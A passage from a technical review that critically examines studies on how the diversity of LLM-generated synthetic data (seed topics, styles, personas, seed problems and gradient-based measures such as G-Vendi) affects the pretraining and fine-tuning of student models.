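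The score also doesn't reflect how evenly the texts are spread over the groups. Ten texts can form six groups as one group of five plus five single texts, or as four pairs plus two single texts. Both samples score 3.6, although half of the first sample belongs together. The effective number from the section on measures is 4.5 for the first sample and 5.7 for the second. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses an effective number for a different purpose. GPT-4o groups a model's 16 answers to a prompt by their reasoning, and the paper calculates the effective number of clusters from the group sizes.

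A more serious problem is that it is almost impossible to tell from ten texts whether a corpus has 100,000 topics or 300,000. Two texts drawn from 100,000 topics have about one chance in 100,000 of sharing a topic, and ten texts form 45 pairs, so about two samples in 5,000 rounds would contain a repeated topic. With 300,000 topics, the expected number is below one. The number of texts per topic hardly changes these odds. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the cluster score was generally higher with 300,000 topics, and that it first rose and then fell as they generated more texts per topic. If they drew the topics at random, both sets should have nearly the same mix of broad fields, and it is hard to see what in the texts could have changed the judge's scores.

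The cluster score is probably a better measure of stylistic diversity than of the number of topics. If a corpus has four formats, a sample of ten texts will usually include most of them, and several of the extracted criteria concern style rather than subject.

Chen and colleagues introduced their score because they found the older measures inconsistent. Self-repetition, the compression ratio, n-gram diversity and perplexity barely changed between the datasets, and the small changes went in different directions. K-means clustering gave the texts on 300,000 topics a lower diversity score than those on 100,000. The k-means result is odd, but the other results are to be expected, because those measures capture wording or predictability and all of the texts came from one prompt template.

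### Three times as many topics

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 10, 20 or 30 texts for each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. Because the six datasets differ in size, they gave them equal weight in training by upweighting, which means repeating a small dataset until it fills a set budget, in this case 4.5 billion tokens. One run through the training mixture includes the smallest dataset nearly eight times and the largest once. Training lasted for 50 or 150 billion tokens, which is 1.3 or 3.9 runs through the 38.5-billion-token mixture, so the actual number of passes over each dataset was higher. The table gives the approximate number of passes and the accuracy for the 350M and 1.4B models.

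| Topics | Texts per topic | Unique tokens | Passes (350M / 1.4B) | 350M | 350M, fine-tuned | 1.4B | 1.4B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.58 billion | 10 / 30 | 50.12 | 51.43 | 54.86 | 57.57 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1.01 billion | 6 / 17 | 50.26 | 51.83 | 55.02 | 58.19 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.48 billion | 4 / 12 | 50.50 | 51.96 | 55.06 | 58.20 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 1.74 billion | 3 / 10 | 50.65 | 52.38 | 55.30 | 58.03 |
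| 300,000 | 20 | 3.04 billion | 2 / 6 | 51.28 | 53.04 | 55.81 | 58.65 |
| 300,000 | 30 | 4.43 billion | 1.3 / 4 | 51.05 | 52.62 | 55.24 | 58.16 |

With the same number of texts per topic, models trained on 300,000 topics scored higher than models trained on 100,000 in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 0.6 points on average. The conclusion that more topics help is based on these comparisons. But tripling the topics also tripled the amount of distinct text and cut the number of training passes over it to a third, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of new subjects and less repetition.

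Other research shows that repeating data can affect results, though a few passes do little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) found that training for several passes on a small set of simple reasoning tasks worked significantly worse than training on the same number of tokens of unique examples. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) call repetition "a dominant confounder" in small experiments on data mixtures. They tried to predict the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, using a sixteenth of the full run's tokens. The predicted share of web text was off by 0.85 (on a scale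 from 0 to 1). When they also shrank the Wikipedia set so that it was repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 0.10.

A formula for the value of repeated text gives a rough idea of what to expect here. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, estimate that r passes through D unique tokens are worth

D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

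tokens of new text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the experiments. The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts for less. Suppose r₁ is 15. Then 10 passes are worth 7.8 passes of new text, and 30 passes are worth 13.8. For the 350M model, the smallest dataset would be worth 4.5 billion tokens and the largest 5.8 billion. For the 1.4B model, the values would be 8.0 and 16.3 billion.

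If repetition explained the results, the largest dataset's advantage over the smallest should have been much bigger in the 1.4B model than in the 350M model. It was smaller, at 0.38 points before fine-tuning compared with 0.93. The 2,000 training runs by Sedova and colleagues also suggest that 10 passes are tolerable. When they mixed scarce text with plenty of fresh text, they got the best results on the scarce kind by reusing it up to 15 to 20 times, depending on the size of the model and the dataset. Upweighting makes the experiment hard to interpret, but that doesn't mean repetition caused the differences.

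Two of the six datasets allow a fairer comparison because they differ almost only in how many topics they cover. One has 30 texts on each of 100,000 topics and the other has 10 texts on each of 300,000 topics, so both contain 3 million texts. Their token counts are also close (1.48 and 1.74 billion), and the formula gives the second dataset a value only 2% to 5% higher.

| Model | 100,000 topics, 30 texts each | 300,000 topics, 10 texts each | Difference | Difference without COPA |
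| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 50.50 | 50.65 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| 350M, fine-tuned | 51.96 | 52.38 | +0.42 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 55.06 | 55.30 | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| 1.4B, fine-tuned | 58.20 | 58.03 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Most of the advantage is gone in the second row, and part of the remaining 0.42 difference is an error. The published average is 52.38, but the eight scores it summarizes average 52.13. Correcting it would reduce the difference to 0.17.

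The rest depends on COPA, a test with only 100 questions, so each question moves the overall average by an eighth of a point. In the 1.4B model before fine-tuning, COPA rose from 72 to 78, while the average of the other seven tests fell by 0.59. The individual test scores were also split almost evenly, with 300,000 topics ahead in 16 of the 32 pairs across the four rows, behind in 15 and level in one.

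The effect of adding topics may vary by subject. Scores on the science questions, which are closest to the content of the synthetic textbooks, rose in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Scores on SIQA, which tests social situations, and WinoGrande, which tests the meaning of pronouns, fell in all four models. More topics may help with factual questions even if the average score doesn't change. But the fine-tuned models start from the pretrained ones, so the four rows represent only two independent pairs of training runs.

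Differences this small could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the diversity measurements ten times, but they report only one accuracy for each trained model, without an error margin. Repeating a run can reverse a small effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without an extra first stage. It repeated the comparison three times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The extra stage improved the models' ability to retrieve text word for word in two of the comparisons and slightly worsened it in the third. The 0.6-point average advantage in Chen and colleagues' original comparison may still be real, because 300,000 topics did better almost every time, but the differences in their fairer comparison are smaller and vary in direction.

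### Too many texts on one topic?

Chen and colleagues also concluded that generating too many texts per topic adds redundancy and harms the student model. They based this on the runs with 300,000 topics, where every model did worse with 30 texts per topic than with 20, by 0.23 to 0.57 points. With 100,000 topics, however, every model did slightly better with 30. If the extra texts were harmful in themselves, scores should have fallen in both cases.

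Upweighting makes the explanation even less plausible. The dataset with 20 texts on each of 300,000 topics has 3.04 billion tokens, so filling the budget of 4.5 billion required repeating about half of it. With 30 texts per topic, new texts on the same topics replaced those repeats. A new text may resemble the earlier ones on its topic, but it can't be more redundant than an exact copy.

Some of the scores behind this conclusion are also questionable. For the 350M model before fine-tuning, the rows for 10 and 20 texts on each of 300,000 topics have five of their eight scores identical to two decimal places, and two others differ by exactly one point. Two separately trained models would hardly ever match that closely, so some figures were probably copied from one row to the other by mistake. The 20-text row is the best of the six for this model.

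The number of topics remains a convenient way to control diversity. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), a fine-tuning study, assumes, based on earlier work, that more seed topics produce more varied data, and creates datasets of different diversity by changing the number of topics.

### Four styles and a choice of readers

The second experiment kept all 620,000 topics and changed the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared four versions:

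- **Topic** is the textbook prompt described above.
- **Topic Styles** asks for one of four formats: a narrative textbook, an academic textbook, a blog post or a WikiHow tutorial.
- **Topic Styles Persona** also gives GPT-4o several randomly chosen personas and has it pick the most suitable one as the reader.
- **Multi-Topic Styles Persona** offers several topics at once and lets GPT-4o combine them.

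Each version produced 10 to 13 billion tokens, which the researchers upweighted to 20 billion. For comparison, they trained models on real text alone and on the two versions of Cosmopedia, reduced to 20 billion tokens.

| Synthetic data | Unique tokens | 350M | 350M, fine-tuned | 1.4B | 1.4B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (real text only) | – | 48.94 | 50.00 | 54.76 | 57.16 |
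| Cosmopedia v0.1 | 22.09 billion | 51.61 | 52.64 | 56.25 | 59.46 |
| Cosmopedia v0.2 | 28.60 billion | 51.59 | 53.29 | 55.84 | 59.46 |
| Topic | 10.44 billion | 51.40 | 53.03 | 56.15 | 59.88 |
| Topic Styles | 12.64 billion | 51.81 | 53.37 | 56.74 | 60.97 |
| Topic Styles Persona | 12.90 billion | 51.92 | 54.29 | 57.82 | 61.32 |
| Multi-Topic Styles Persona | 12.27 billion | 51.74 | 54.06 | 56.99 | 60.59 |

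Adding styles and personas to the Topic prompt raised the 350M model's accuracy by 0.52 points before fine-tuning and 1.26 points after, and the 1.4B model's by 1.67 and 1.44 points. Unlike the effect of more topics, these gains don't depend on the COPA test. Without it, they are 0.74, 1.15, 1.48 and 1.03 points, in the same order. Scores improved in 31 of the 32 individual comparisons.

Repetition doesn't explain the difference either. The 1.4B model read the Topic data about 5.3 times and the Topic Styles Persona data about 4.3 times. By the formula above, again with r₁ at 15, the lower repetition makes the second dataset worth only about 3% more. Both datasets come from the same generator and the same list of topics. This comparison is the study's best evidence that diversity improves a pretrained model, though it too relies on one training run per model.

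Both styles and personas helped, but by inconsistent amounts. In the 1.4B model, styles added 0.59 points before fine-tuning and personas another 1.08. After fine-tuning, styles added 1.09 points and personas 0.35. With only one run for each prompt, these results can't show which matters more.

The gain also fits the idea that overlearned patterns harm the student, since the list of topics stayed the same. But a persona can change the content as well as the style, as with the academic who studies historical clothing in the previous section. A WikiHow tutorial also contains different facts from a textbook chapter on the same subject, because it has to explain how to do something. The experiment shows that writing about a topic in several ways works better than writing about it in one, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the varied style or the extra content.

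It's also unclear how different the four styles were. The prompt for the narrative textbook specifies a captivating style like that of the journalist Michael Lewis. The published result, on plate tectonics, begins by defining the lithosphere and then lists three types of plate boundary, as a conventional textbook would. GPT-4o seems to have followed the topic much more closely than the style, as GPT-4o-mini did with SimpleStories.

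Offering GPT-4o several topics at once lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 0.18 to 0.83 points compared with Topic Styles Persona, and the cluster score was also lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's freedom to combine topics led to redundancy. A generator that can choose among its seeds may well keep choosing the familiar ones and never use some topics. The same could happen with personas, since GPT-4o also chose the reader, but any such effect was evidently too small to cancel the benefit. In a later talk, *Entropy by Design*, co-author Marah Abdin argues that synthetic data pipelines "plateau into self-similarity" at scale unless their designers build in variety, both in structure and in what she calls cognitive levers.

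### Cosmopedia as a test of the score

The two versions of Cosmopedia are a small independent test of the cluster score, because Chen and colleagues didn't design them. Hugging Face had optimized the prompts for the second version, but it was less diverse than the first by the cluster score. Chen and colleagues write that models trained on the second version performed worse as a result.

The table doesn't support this. With the 350M model, version 0.2 scored 0.02 points lower before fine-tuning and 0.65 higher after it. With the 1.4B model, it scored 0.41 lower before fine-tuning and the same after it. The only clear deficit, 0.41 points, came from two tests, BoolQ and COPA, on which version 0.2 scored about 4 points lower. It scored higher on five of the other six. If the cluster score could predict which of two datasets makes the better model, it should have done so here.

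Topic Styles Persona beat both versions of Cosmopedia in every column, by 0.31 to 1.98 points, but each side had advantages. Cosmopedia had more unique text, and the 1.4B model trained on it at most about two and a half times. But Mixtral, which generated Cosmopedia, is a weaker model than GPT-4o, and all of the new prompts required a multiple-choice question at the end of each text. Seven of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so practice with the format may have helped. The comparison between the Topic prompt and Topic Styles Persona doesn't have this problem because both prompts require the question.

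### Which generator, and how much synthetic text

To compare generators, Chen and colleagues used the Topic Styles Persona prompt with four models and trained only 350M-parameter models on the output. Each dataset had between 4 and 5 billion tokens, upweighted to 5 billion where necessary, so little data was repeated.

| Generator | 350M | 350M, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 51.61 | 52.85 |
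| GPT-3.5 | 51.23 | 52.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.22 | 52.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50.86 | 52.17 |
| All four, mixed | 51.72 | 53.02 |

The ranking matches the cluster scores, in which GPT-4o's texts were more varied than GPT-3.5's and Llama's more varied than Mistral's. But a more capable model also makes fewer factual mistakes and explains things more clearly, so diversity is only one possible reason for the ranking. A mixture of all four might show the effect of diversity by itself, since most of its texts come from weaker generators. The mixture came first, but its leads of 0.11 and 0.17 points over GPT-4o alone are too small to mean much with one run per model.

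Later studies found less benefit from strong generators, at least when the generator rewrites existing web pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found no consistent gain from generators with more than about 1 billion parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters weren't necessarily better. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the generator with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data of the four compared. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because a model that rewrites a page can take its facts from the page, whereas one given only a topic and some keywords has to supply them itself.

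The last experiment varied the share of synthetic text. Chen and colleagues took the 12.9 billion tokens from the Topic Styles Persona prompt and weighted them to count as 1, 5, 10, 20, 34 or 50 billion tokens, alongside 34 billion real tokens. The 350M model's accuracy generally rose up to 20 billion, when synthetic text made up 37% of the mixture, and dropped significantly beyond 34 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that weighting the synthetic data too heavily introduces redundancy.

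Repetition of whole texts is unlikely to be the reason. If training stayed at 50 billion tokens, the model went through the synthetic data only 2.3 times at the highest setting, compared with 1.4 times at the best one, and in earlier work even four passes did little harm. Between those two settings, the real text used in training fell from about 31 billion tokens to 20 billion. The decline may have come from this loss of real text, or from the growing proportion of texts that share a few templates. Generating more synthetic text from the same prompt, instead of repeating the same 12.9 billion tokens, wouldn't have separated these two causes either, because the share of real text would have shrunk just as much.

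### Does the correlation show a cause?

Chen and colleagues summarize their experiments by plotting model accuracy against cluster score, with one point per synthetic dataset, and drawing a straight line through the points. Accuracy rises with the score for both model sizes, before and after fine-tuning. For the 1.4B model, the line is based on at most twelve datasets, six from the topic experiment and six from the prompt experiment.

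The two groups differ in more than diversity. The first six datasets have between 0.6 and 4.4 billion unique tokens and made up 12% of the training mixture, while the other six have between 10 and 29 billion and made up 37%. Any measure that is higher for the second group will correlate with accuracy, whether it reflects diversity, the amount of text or some other difference between the groups. A convincing correlation would have to hold within each group. In the topic experiment, however, the accuracy differences are small and partly unreliable, and in the prompt experiment, the two versions of Cosmopedia don't fit the pattern.

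The researchers' case for the score is also somewhat circular. They prefer it to the older measures partly because it agrees with the student models' performance, then treat that agreement as evidence that diversity improves performance. If someone compares eight measures on a dozen datasets, one measure may well correlate with accuracy by chance. Choosing the measure first and then testing its predictions on new datasets would rule this out.

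According to the paper, diversity in pretraining data matters more for accuracy after fine-tuning than before it. This holds for the 350M model, where adding styles and personas raised accuracy by 1.26 points after fine-tuning and 0.52 before. It does not hold for the 1.4B model, where the gains were 1.44 points after and 1.67 before. Tripling the number of topics while keeping the same number of texts per topic also raised the 1.4B model's average accuracy less after fine-tuning (0.29 points) than before (0.47).

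The paper also states that larger models need and benefit from more diversity. Before fine-tuning, the 1.4B model gained more from styles and personas than the 350M model, but less from additional topics (0.47 points compared with 0.70). Neither difference can establish a trend, because the paper tested only two model sizes, with one run of each.

Later work has used stronger designs. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues ran more than 300 training runs on reasoning data, controlling for the amount and quality of the data so that a dataset couldn't score well just because it was larger. A similar experiment on seed topics in pretraining would compare datasets of equal size, say 3 million texts each, generated from 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 600,000 topics. Each model would make the same number of passes over its data, and the researchers would train several models per dataset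 to measure how much results vary between runs. They would also have to leave Wikipedia out of the real text and ask the models questions about topics that only some of the datasets contain.

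## Math problems generated from few or many seeds

In July 2026, researchers published an experiment that varied the number of seeds while keeping the number of distinct examples nearly constant. The seed-topic study had not done this. The new experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Its seeds came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems written by people, with about 7,400 for training and 1,300 for testing. Each problem takes a few steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the answer is always a positive whole number.

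The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one seed problem at a time and asked for a similar problem with new names and a new setting. One example in their prompt rewrites a problem about Natalia selling clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May as one about Ryan selling eight packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. They requested more rewrites per seed for datasets with fewer seeds. GPT-5.2 then wrote the solutions, and GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in any problem whose answer wasn't a positive whole number.

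| Share of GSM8K used as seeds | Seed problems (approx.) | Rewrites per seed | Total problems (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 | 7,000 |
| 0.2% | 15 | 499 | 7,500 |
| 0.5% | 37 | 199 | 7,400 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 | 7,400 |
| 2% | 148 | 49 | 7,400 |
| 5% | 370 | 19 | 7,400 |
| 10% | 740 | 9 | 7,400 |
| 100% | 7,400 | 1 | 7,400 |

Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, was more accurate on GSM8K's test problems when fine-tuned on datasets generated from more seeds. A 3-billion-parameter model followed the same trend. Training on the dataset generated from 7,400 seeds even led to higher accuracy than training on the original human-written problems.

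All eight datasets contain thousands of different stories,

The datasets differed in more than the number of seeds. The first seven also include the seed problems themselves, so the number of human-written problems rises from 7 to 740. That is unlikely to explain the trend, because the last dataset contains none and still gave better results than the human-written set. Those better results may be due less to diversity than to GPT-5.2, which was told to write out clear reasoning steps. The researchers also chose when to stop training by testing the student on 200 problems held back from the same dataset. With seven seeds, those 200 problems closely resemble the training problems, so the test can't detect whether the student has learned only seven templates.

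An earlier experiment on harder problems had a similar result. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions to human-written competition problems. When they increased the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500 and kept the number of question-solution pairs the same, accuracy rose by 10.5 points. The smaller set had more solutions per question instead of more rewrites, but the extra solutions didn't make up for having fewer questions.

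Missing content and overlearned patterns could both explain these results. Examining the wrong answers might distinguish the two, because a student that has overlearned seven templates would apply the steps of a seed's solution to problems that need different steps.

### Telling bad text from missing topics

The July 2026 group ran this experiment to test two new measures. Fidelity is how closely generated text resembles a reference dataset, and diversity is how well the generated text covers the dataset's range. Both use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, measured as the amount of weight moved times the distance.

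The method first reduces each dataset to a short summary:

1. An embedding model turns every text into a point.
2. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a set of round clouds, sorts them into groups. Each group has a center, a spread and a weight, the weight being its share of the texts. A standard statistical criterion picks the number of groups, from 5 to 100.
3. The distance between two groups combines the distance between their centers with the difference in their spreads.

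For fidelity, each group in the generated data moves to the nearest group in the reference, however much weight has already arrived there. The cost is

Σ_i α_i × min_j ‖θ_i − η_j‖,

where α_i is the weight of generated group i, θ_i is its position, and the η_j are the positions of the reference groups. A low cost means high fidelity. Diversity depends on the weights instead, and suffers when the generated data has too much text in some groups and too little in others.

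As a simplified example, suppose the reference consists of problems about shopping, speed and ages, a third each, and the distance between any two groups is 1. The table shows three possible generated datasets. The diversity cost is the cost of evening out the weights after every generated group has moved to its nearest reference group. The last column is the ordinary transport cost from the generated data to the reference.

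| Generated data | Fidelity cost | Diversity cost | Ordinary transport cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half shopping, half speed, no ages | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A third each, but badly written, so that every group lies 1/3 from its reference group | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 80% shopping, 10% speed, 10% ages | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the first row, a third of the data has to move a distance of 1 to ages, half of it from shopping and half from speed. In the second row, all of the data has to move, but only a third as far. The ordinary cost is therefore the same for both, although the first developer needs more seeds and the second needs a better generator.

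The third dataset shows how this notion of diversity differs from the recall measure that Verine and colleagues use. All three groups are present, so recall is perfect under its original definition, but the diversity cost is higher than for the dataset with no age problems. The two approaches may differ less in practice. The July 2026 group found that the usual estimate of recall is affected by uneven weights, and that it gave similar results to their own measure on Wikipedia text.

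The group tested the measures on ten collections of text, each with ten categories from Wikipedia or scientific papers, by adding one category at a time. Diversity rose with the number of categories in every collection, while fidelity showed no significant trend in eight. When they replaced computer science papers with text on physics, philosophy and art, fidelity fell, as expected.

The math problems were harder to summarize because their embeddings didn't form separate groups, so the researchers skipped the grouping and treated every problem and every solution as a separate point. They used the synthetic dataset with 7,400 seeds as the reference instead of GSM8K, because a comparison with GSM8K would have counted GPT-4.1's writing style as a difference in the problems.

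Across the seven datasets with fewer seeds, the diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the student's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy and the score both rise with the number of seeds, so almost any measure that reacts to the seeds would have a high correlation. The group didn't compare their score with the Vendi score or a simple count of seeds. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.67, which isn't statistically significant, but with only seven datasets a correlation needs to exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant, so the data can't rule out a connection with fidelity.

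Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on the fidelity and diversity metrics of the time and concluded that all were flawed. Known faults included sensitivity to outliers and unclear upper and lower limits. The transport measures are newer, but transport costs are also hard to interpret in isolation because they are in units of embedding distance. Comparisons are meaningful only between datasets scored with the same embedding model and reference.

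### Measuring what an example teaches

Jung and colleagues looked for a measure of diversity that needs no reference and doesn't depend on the wording of the examples, so they used gradients. The gradient of an example is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number shows how much the model's error on that example would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the error.

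Gradients also show, approximately, how much one example helps with another. Suppose a model takes a small training step of size η on example z. Its error l on some other example z′ then falls by about

η × ∇l(z) · ∇l(z′),

where ∇l is the gradient and the dot means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If the gradients point the same way, practicing one problem helps with the other. If they are at right angles, it doesn't help, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm.

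Jung and colleagues reason that a developer who doesn't know what problems the student model will face should pick examples whose gradients point in many directions. This assumes that all directions are equally likely to be useful, which can't be literally true. For example, problems with garbled text probably produce unusual gradients too, but developers don't want more of them.

Their measure, G-Vendi, takes four steps:

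1. Have a small existing model, the proxy, compute the gradient for each example. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, and counted only its error on the solution, given the problem.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1.
3. Shrink it from half a billion numbers to 1,024 with a random projection, which nearly preserves the similarities between gradients.
4. Calculate the ordinary Vendi score, with the dot products of the shortened gradients as the similarities.

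The earlier problems about the baker, the chemist and the jeweler would have a G-Vendi score of 1 if gradients captured only the equation, and a Vendi score of 3 if embeddings captured only the stories.

Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as having no upper limit, but with 1,024 numbers per gradient it can't exceed 1,024. Their published scores are mostly around 100 or lower, so the limit hardly matters for datasets of the size they used. Scaling the gradients to length 1 matters more. An example that is trivial for the proxy may have a tiny gradient, but after scaling it counts as much as an example the model would learn a lot from.

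### Three hundred training runs

G-Vendi was tested on math problems and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model generated a pool of 1.5 million examples. Every prompt included five random examples from existing datasets, which for math were GSM8K and MATH.

From these pools they took 300 subsets, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples each for math and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference. Because random subsets would all have been about equally diverse, they also built diverse subsets by drawing evenly from clusters and narrow ones by starting with a few examples and repeatedly adding similar ones, then mixed the results. They used both embeddings and gradients so that the subsets would also vary on rival measures of diversity.

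They then trained a student model (Llama-3.2-1B for math) on each subset and tested it on seven benchmarks per task, none of which were sources of the examples. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the students' performance.

| Measure | Math | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of skills, as labeled by a language model | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
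| Average dissimilarity of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word runs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

G-Vendi performed best on both tasks, although its proxy model is 14 times smaller than the embedding model. The correlation for perplexity changed sign between the tasks. All the examples for a task came from one generator and one kind of prompt, which rules out many of the differences that confounded the comparison of the LLM cluster score with accuracy.

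The subsets may still differ in difficulty. A narrow subset that grows from a few easy problems will consist mostly of easy problems, and the student model trained on it may do badly for that reason. The benchmarks also weren't equally unfamiliar, since one of the seven math benchmarks, GSM-IC, consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added.

Students trained on 10,000 diverse math problems often beat those trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. On the GSM8K and MATH test problems themselves, dataset size mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt, but once a subset of 100,000 problems had a G-Vendi score of about 40, further increases didn't reliably help. The GSM8K experiment of July 2026 also tested students on the same kind of problem as the seeds, but its least diverse datasets had only 7 or 15 seeds, which is probably well within the range where low diversity hurts.

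### Many personas or many example problems

Jung and colleagues also directly compared the two ways of getting variety. They generated two datasets of 100,000 math problems, using prompts that contained example problems and personas from Persona Hub. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. They drew five samples of each size from each dataset, and the table gives the averages.

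| | Size | Score on unfamiliar problems | G-Vendi | Vendi score of embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

Students learned much more from DiverseReason, the dataset with many example problems. Those trained on 10,000 of its problems outperformed those trained on 50,000 from DiversePersona. At the smaller size, the Vendi score of embeddings is higher for DiversePersona, and at the larger size the difference between the datasets' scores is smaller than the variation between samples. G-Vendi is higher for DiverseReason at both sizes.

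The Persona Hub paper lacked this comparison, which goes against relying on personas for math. DiversePersona had 99% fewer example problems and a hundred times as many personas, and the extra personas didn't make up for the missing problems. Because both numbers changed at once, the comparison doesn't show that personas add nothing.

The result also casts doubt on the transport measure of diversity, which uses embeddings. Every rewrite in the July 2026 datasets had a new story, so the stories were probably about as varied with 7 seeds as with 740. Differences between the embeddings could therefore reflect the kinds of problem. No one has tested the transport measure on data like DiversePersona, where the stories vary widely but the problems don't.

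Examples from Jung and colleagues suggest that gradients capture reasoning and embeddings capture topics. For a problem about friends who collect Pokémon cards, the nearest neighbor by embedding is another problem about Pokémon cards, while the nearest by gradient is a problem about lemons in which, as in the original, each person has some number more than, or some multiple of, what another person has.

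But the solutions in these examples also start alike. The Pokémon and lemon solutions both open with nearly the same sentence about proceeding step by step from the information given. The other two published examples also have similar openings. In one, the original solution and its gradient neighbor both start with what is given and introduce the next quantity with "we can calculate" and "as follows", while the embedding neighbor opens differently. The proxy's gradient comes from its error on the words of the solution, so a shared stock phrase would make two gradients more similar. G-Vendi may therefore measure some mixture of reasoning and phrasing. Jung and colleagues also note that they chose their examples from gradient clusters that were easy to interpret, and that many other clusters weren't.

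### Generating problems where gradients are sparse

If varied gradients make better students, a developer can try to produce them on purpose. Prismatic Synthesis, the algorithm that gives the paper its title, starts from an existing dataset and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradients of all examples in the pool and sort them into clusters with k-means. The number of clusters is 1% of the number of examples.
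2. Have the generator write new problems, with five random examples from the pool in each prompt.
3. Keep only the new problems whose gradients fall into the smaller half of the clusters.

Suppose the pool has 100,000 problems in 1,000 clusters. The program discards a new problem about ages if it falls in a cluster that already has 400 members, but would keep a problem that falls in a cluster of 20. This selection changes the mix of problems in the pool without steering the generator toward rare ones. The developer still pays to generate the discarded problems, and the pool can't include a kind of problem that the generator never writes.

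Problems with errors may also fall into small clusters, so the method needs a separate quality check. Jung and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model solve each new math problem three times and kept the problem if at least two answers agreed. They also removed any problem that resembled a test problem.

To test whether the gradients helped, the researchers compared Prismatic Synthesis with two simpler methods at sizes up to 100,000 problems. One used only random example problems in the prompts, and the other added a persona. The persona method produced the best student models below about 5,000 problems, but that advantage soon disappeared. Both simpler methods stopped improving between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, while Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar plateau for personas. In that study, the benefit leveled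 off when about 6,500 questions were expanded to 300,000 by rephrasing them or adding personas, whereas new questions generated from 2,000 documents kept helping at up to 150 questions per document.

Jung and colleagues then generated a million math problems, called PrismMath, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The table compares the model's percent accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning and with that of two other models of the same size. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and GSM8K Platinum is a corrected version of the GSM8K test.

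| Model | Size of the model that wrote the solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K Platinum | Average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (starting point) | – | 14.2 | 9.9 | 96.1 | 54.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 671 billion | 50.0 | 35.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 671 billion | 54.7 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 72.8 |
| PrismMath-7B | 32 billion | 57.1 | 38.3 | 96.0 | 75.3 |

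PrismMath-7B beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six of the seven tests, and Jung and colleagues present this as showing that more diverse data can beat data from a generator 20 times as large. The lead is modest, and more than a third of it comes from GSM8K, where the starting model already scored slightly higher than PrismMath-7B. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions was also trained on the output of the 671-billion-parameter one, so the larger model contributed indirectly. The comparison with random examples and personas is better evidence for the method than this table.

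The gain was larger on natural language inference. A student model trained on 515,000 synthetic examples averaged 74.3% on eight tests, while one trained on 943,000 examples from existing datasets averaged 66.2%.

### How far gradient measures carry over

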